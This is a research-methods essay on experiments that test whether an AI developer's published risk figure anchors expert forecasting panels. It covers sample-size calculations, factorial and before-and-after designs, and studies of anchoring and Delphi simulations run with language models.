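Roth and Wohlfart (2018) avoided deceiving participants in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* by using real forecasts that differed. In the summer of 2017, they asked 1,124 Americans in full-time work how likely US output was to fall in the last quarter of the year. They then showed each person one of two forecasts, chosen at random from a pair in a survey of professional forecasters. One was 35%, from the most pessimistic forecaster, and the other was 5%, from one of the most optimistic. When people revised their own estimates, they gave the forecast a weight of about a third. Two weeks later, the researchers questioned 737 of them again without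 repeating the forecast, and about 40% of the effect remained.

People who were less sure of their first answer moved further, which Roth and Wohlfart take as a sign of rational learning. But under Lee and Morewedge's account, anchoring would produce the same pattern, since an unsure person finds a wider range of answers plausible. Roth and Wohlfart put about ten minutes of other questions between the forecast and the final estimate to weaken any anchoring. An AI panel could copy this delay and the later survey.

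For AI-related risks, genuine figures that far apart already exist. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the upper quartile for an outbreak in 2028 was 200 times the lower, so the organisers could truthfully show one arm a low answer from it and another arm a high one. This would measure the effect of seeing another forecaster's figure, which may differ from the effect of seeing a developer's. To come closer to testing a developer's figure, the organisers could ask LEAP members who work for AI companies for permission to use their forecasts, and show each arm one such employee's answer. Even a genuine forecast can mislead if the organisers picked it for being extreme, so they should show everyone the full range afterwards.

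The organisers could also invent a developer and tell panelists it is fictional. All panelists would read the same description of Company X, its model and its test results, and only the company's stated probability would vary. Nobody could have seen the figure in the news, and the organisers could change the source as well, for example by attributing the same number to a university laboratory. However, panelists may take less care over a company that doesn't exist. They would also know nothing of its record, so the result would be weak evidence of how much they trust a particular real developer.

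If the experiment uses a real developer, some panelists in the no-figure arm may already know the developer's figure, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The organisers should ask panelists whether they knew it only after the final estimate, because asking earlier would draw attention to the figure. Panelists in different arms may also discuss the experiment with each other, or guess its purpose and give the answer they think the organisers want. They may also distrust a figure far outside the plausible range.

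If panelists discuss their answers, those answers are no longer independent observations. With groups of six whose answers correlate at 0.2 after discussion, each arm needs twice as many people, and the organisers must assign whole groups to arms. Measuring the figure's effect on private estimates first, and studying discussion separately, would take fewer people.

Economists have already used this kind of random assignment with experts. In *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar describe an experiment that gives financial market experts in Germany information about their peers' growth forecasts. The registered trial *Recession Spillovers* divided economic experts in several countries into two groups in December 2023 and told one group the probability of a US recession. AI risk experts would presumably accept similar treatment, as long as the organisers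 told them beforehand that packets might differ.

### Crossing the figure with evidence and order

A developer's figure may have less influence on panelists who have plenty of other evidence. To find out, the organisers would need to vary the figure and the evidence in the same experiment, and they could also vary the order of the documents. A factorial design, which tests every combination, would then require eight packets. Each would contain a low or a high figure, either the developer's selection of evidence or an outside editor's fuller set, and the developer's summary at the front or the back.

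The effect of each factor is the average log-odds among panelists who had one version minus the average among those who had the other. Since every panelist counts in all three comparisons, the experiment needs no more people than one that varies only the figure. It can also show whether the factors affect one another. Suppose the panel's answers, averaged over both orders, came out like this:

| | Developer's selection | Editor's fuller set |
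|---|---|---|
| Low figure | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| High figure | 2.0% | 1.6% |

In these invented results, the high figure multiplied the odds by 5.1 among panelists with the developer's selection and by 2.0 among those with the fuller set. The fuller set therefore reduced the figure's influence by a factor of 2.5. If real results were similar, an organiser who couldn't keep a developer's figure from the panel could still limit the harm by improving the rest of the packet.

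Order is the easiest factor to interpret because it shouldn't affect the estimates. If the two orders give different averages and chance can't explain the gap, we can tell that panelists have made a mistake without knowing the right answer. The evidence and the developer's figure should both have some effect, so a difference caused by either one isn't necessarily an error.

The fuller set of evidence will normally be longer, and tired panelists may read it less carefully. The organisers could add neutral background pages to the shorter packet to even out the length, and record how long each page stays open. The page times would also show whether panelists who got the summary last ever reached it. The developer's figure shouldn't come with an explanation that mentions tests only some panelists can see. Otherwise, the low and high figures would also come with different evidence.

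### Estimating before and after

A third experiment measures how far each person's estimate moves. Everyone reads the packet without the figure and gives a first estimate. Half of them then see the figure, while the other half, the control group, spends the same amount of time on another task, such as rereading the question. Everyone then gives a second estimate.

The control arm is needed because people change their answers anyway. Someone who meant 2% but typed 20% will correct the mistake the second time and appear to have moved towards a low figure. Suppose the typical panelist who sees a figure of 0.1% goes from 2% to 1%, while the typical member of the control arm goes from 2% to 1.6%. Without the control arm, the figure's weight would seem to be 23%. Subtracting the control arm's change in log-odds reduces the estimate to 16%.

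Parry and colleagues had no such arm, but they could have created one, without deceiving anyone, by waiting until after the second estimate to tell half the forecasters the trial's result.

To check whether the first estimate anchors the second, the organisers can add two groups that give only a final estimate, one with the figure and one without. If the figure has less effect on people who recorded an estimate first, then recording it changed how much weight they gave the figure. This alone wouldn't show that the rule makes panels more accurate, since those people may have adjusted their estimates too little.

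### How many panelists

The number of people needed depends on how widely their answers vary. For a comparison of two arms, the usual formula is

people per arm = 15.7 × (standard deviation / shift)² × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between first and final estimates, and zero if there is no first estimate. The 15.7 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the stated size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

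Parry and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of the standard deviation. It is easiest to work in base-10 log-odds, where one unit is a factor of ten. (A unit equals 2.3 of the natural log-odds in the earlier examples.) The quartiles of the outbreak forecasts, 0.005% and 1%, are −4.3 and −2.0 on this scale. In a bell curve, the quartiles lie 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is 2.3/1.35, or about 1.7. To detect a shift of half a unit, roughly a threefold change in the odds, the organisers would need the following numbers:

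| Correlation between first and final estimates | People per arm |
|---|---|
| No first estimate | about 180 |
| 0.5 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 35 |

Collecting a first estimate before panelists read the packet makes the packet's effect much easier to measure, because most of the variation comes from long-standing differences between people. One panelist says 0.001% and another says 5%, whatever the packet contains. Organisers can remove most of that variation by comparing each person's later estimate with their first.

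Parry's team surveyed 77 people. An experiment that split them into two arms without collecting first estimates would have had about a 25% chance of detecting a threefold shift, and the shift would have had to be about twelvefold for the chance of detection to reach the usual 80%. If the experiment had collected first estimates that correlated at 0.8 with the final ones, the chance of detecting a threefold shift would have been 57%. Only 65 of the 77 also completed the second survey. If the same share dropped out of a new experiment, the organisers would have to recruit 78 people per arm, about as many as the entire survey had, to end with 66.

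The three-arm experiment would therefore need 234 recruits if it collected both first and final estimates, or about 540 if it collected only final estimates, before allowing for dropouts. LEAP's 339 experts could fill the smaller version. That version would cost $234,000 at the $1,000 that Righetti paid each expert for about five hours' work, though a shorter task should cost less.

Testing whether the factors change one another's effects takes far more people than measuring each effect separately. With first estimates correlated at 0.8, about 132 people in total would be enough to detect the figure's average effect in the invented factorial results, but it would take about 820 to detect that better evidence weakens that effect by a factor of 2.5. No existing AI risk panel seems to have that many experts. A first factorial experiment should therefore aim to measure the separate effects of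 the figure, evidence and order, and treat any sign of interaction between them as something to test in a later study.

The experiment needs fewer people if the two figures are further apart. If the index is 0.25, figures of 0.1% and 10% will produce a gap of about half a unit between the arms. Figures of 0.1% and 1% will produce half that gap, which takes four times as many people to detect.

A planner who relied on the average effect in the anchoring literature, 0.825 standard deviations, would conclude that 24 people per arm were enough. With answers as scattered as those in Parry's survey, an effect of that size would change the odds 25-fold. A much smaller effect would still matter to a regulator, and an experiment that small would probably miss it.

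The standard deviation of 1.7 is uncertain. If the forecasts followed a bell curve on the log-odds scale, their median would be about 0.07%, but it was 0.3%. The lower half of the answers must therefore be much more spread out than the upper half, and the quartiles don't show how low the lowest quarter went. The correlation of 0.8 is also only an assumption, so the organisers should measure both it and the standard deviation in a small pilot. They should also decide in advance how to handle answers of exactly 0%, which have no log-odds, and check the result with a method that uses only the ranks of the answers.

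### Separating bias from learning

Seeing the developer's figure could make a panel's estimates more accurate. To find out, the organisers can include questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how many participants in an unfinished laboratory trial will succeed. The developer predicts the answers, a random half of the panel sees those predictions, and the organisers compare the two halves' accuracy once the results are known. Parry and colleagues asked 12 questions of this type and scored respondents on them, but they didn't test the effect of a developer's prediction.

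Here are four invented questions about the share of participants who will complete a task:

| | Panel's first estimate | Developer's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Task B | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| Task C | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Task D | 5% | 2% | 4% |

In log-odds, the weight that would have brought the panel closest to the results, judged by squared error, is

best weight = Σ(developer − panel)(result − panel) / Σ(developer − panel)²

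which comes to 0.30 here. A panel that moved halfway to the developer's prediction each time therefore moved too far. Yet it still did better than it would have done by staying put, because 0.5 is closer to 0.30 than zero is. So a test of whether the figure improved accuracy isn't enough by itself. The organisers also need to compare the weight panelists gave the figure with the weight it deserved.

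Sometimes forecasters should give a stated number nearly all the weight. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes language-model forecasters that can run with or without a crowd's estimate, such as the price on a prediction market. For questions that had one, the crowd's estimate was the most powerful single input. If researchers measured only how far forecasters moved toward that estimate, a forecaster who copied it would look badly anchored.

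A developer could get four questions right by luck, so the organisers would want dozens. The best weight for a developer's figure on short-term questions is probably too high for questions about disaster, because a developer has less to lose by skewing its figure for a rare harm. If the developer already knows how the trial is going, its predictions will also look more skilful than they are, which would inflate the weight further.

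Another method is to give panelists a number that they know is random. In one pair of arms, panelists see a figure of either 0.1% or 10%, attributed to the developer. In another pair, each panelist draws one of two cards bearing the same numbers, so she knows her number is random. If the index is 0.35 for the developer's figures and 0.10 for the cards, the 0.10 is anchoring, and the difference of 0.25 is a rough measure of how much panelists moved because of who supplied the number. But random numbers seem to anchor people less than relevant ones do, so part of the 0.25 could also be anchoring.

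Economists also use messages whose reliability they set themselves, which lets them calculate how much a message should change someone's estimate. Suppose the organisers know whether a model passed a confidential safety test. They tell panelists that a computer will always report "passed" if it did, and will also report "passed" half the time if it didn't. This imitates a developer that sometimes hides bad news, except that panelists know how often it does so. A "passed" report should halve the odds that the model failed, so a panelist who starts with a 20% chance of failure should end at 11%. If she ends at 3%, she has trusted the message too much, and if she stays at 20%, she has ignored evidence.

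Panelists know the rule, so nobody deceives them, and the method works even when their starting estimates differ widely. It can't show how dishonest they think a real developer is, but it does separate misjudging a developer's honesty from failing to use that judgement correctly, two mistakes that the other experiments combine.

### Trying the packet on language models first

Human experiments are expensive, so it makes sense to look for faults in the packet first. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a cheap way to do this, using Delphi panels in which language models played the panelists and the facilitator. Each panel typically had five members, all the same model in different roles, such as a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

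To test whether the panels used their evidence, Lorenz and Fritz left out one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to predict it from the other agents' results. They repeated this with different parts of the packet removed. When the panels had only anonymous numbers, the correlation between predictions and actual results was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 software vulnerabilities. When they also had descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.92. On a third benchmark, BountyBench, the correlation rose less, from 0.30 to 0.71.

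Leaving out a strong agent lowers the average of the remaining scores, and leaving out a weak one raises it. A panel that guesses near that average will therefore tend to guess too low for strong agents and too high for weak ones, so the negative correlations don't mean that the panels reasoned backwards. Most of the improvement came from revealing which agents were involved, and a description of the benchmark alone barely helped.

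An organiser could do the same with a risk packet by removing the developer's summary, then the laboratory trial, then the baseline, and checking which removal changes the estimate most. The organiser could also test the effect of adding material. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 expert study of melting ice sheets and added observations made since 2018, the median estimates of one model's panel fell by 11% to 28%.

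The runs that they report cost about $530 in total. Repeating the Cybench workshop with GPT-5.1 cost $1.69.

Their most useful finding for someone writing a packet came from a repeat of SaferAI's ransomware study. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. Panelists then had to estimate the mean ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five members of each language-model panel started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000 and so averages in the victims who pay nothing. The researchers had meant the average among victims who pay, but the models' reading fits the literal wording at least as well. Once the researchers made this clear, every model's first answer for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

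Discussion made the problem worse in one panel. Only one member of the Claude Opus 4.1 panel had started from $550,000. After the discussion showed that the others' estimates were much lower, it described itself as an outlier and cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000. The corresponding member of the GPT-5.1 panel kept its answer, writing that the others were probably confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

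The misunderstanding didn't appear in the Opus panel's written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found it only by reading the models' longer reasoning traces, which human panelists don't produce. Human experts' written reasons can be just as incomplete. Fewer than 1% of them mentioned the panel's average or its feedback, although the experts' estimates also moved closer together in the second round. The organisers of a human experiment should therefore ask each panelist to state the baseline in her own words before she uses it.

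### Why language models can't replace people in tests of anchoring

A language-model panel can match people's answers to one packet and still react differently when the packet changes. On the Cybench tasks, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the two human groups by an average of 5 percentage points, while the human groups differed from each other by 16.6. These answers were all based on the same documents, so a test of anchoring would need to change a number in the packet and compare how far each panel's estimates move. Studies of language models suggest that the size of this shift depends heavily on the model.

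Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. On above-or-below questions, such as one about the number of fjords in Norway, the average anchoring index ranged from 0.28 to 0.62, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 in studies of people. Across these questions and others that mentioned irrelevant numbers, the researchers found clear anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. Models that reason at length before answering were the least affected, but no method the researchers tried removed the effect.

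These indices may be slightly too high because Huang and colleagues counted movement away from the anchor as positive, so it added to movement toward the anchor instead of offsetting it.

A more recent test separates anchoring from trust in the source, as the experiment with cards would. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gave models numbers that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5 on 50 factual questions. The prompt attributed the number sometimes to an unrelated random-number generator and sometimes to a reliable reference source. With random numbers, the average anchoring index, measured on a log scale, was small for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model whose answers shifted almost as much as the random numbers did.

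Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20. An organiser could therefore make anchoring look severe or negligible by choosing the model and the answer format. The low indices are also hard to apply to risk panels, because several of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly. A wrong number is unlikely to change an answer that a model can already get right, but the probability of an AI catastrophe has no known answer.

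A model's confidence also seems to affect how easily it is anchored. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, while less confident models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. People who are unsure may be easier to anchor as well. But a model's confidence depends on how its developer trained it, so even if confidence affects people and models in the same way, the size of the effect in one can't be used to predict its size in the other. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes research in which language models reproduced several human biases, but not necessarily to the same degree.

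Adding more language-model panelists doesn't solve this. In Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of the ransomware study, when one model played different roles, its first estimates were only 2.4 points apart, and feedback reduced the gap to 0.5. When two different models played the same role, their estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. A panel of 66 copies of one model would therefore mostly give a precise measurement of that model's habits. Murray and colleagues' risk-modelling method allows language models as estimators only after they have been compared with human experts, and comparing them on anchoring would require running the human experiment.

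Language models also lack some of the pressures that act on human panelists, such as the hope of consulting work from the developer, or tiredness that makes them stop reading before the annex. But a model's training data may include the developer's published figure, so removing the figure from the packet doesn't guarantee that the no-figure arm is free of its influence. And if the organisers use a developer's own model to test a packet about that developer's product, the developer supplies all of the panelists as well as the figure and much of the evidence.
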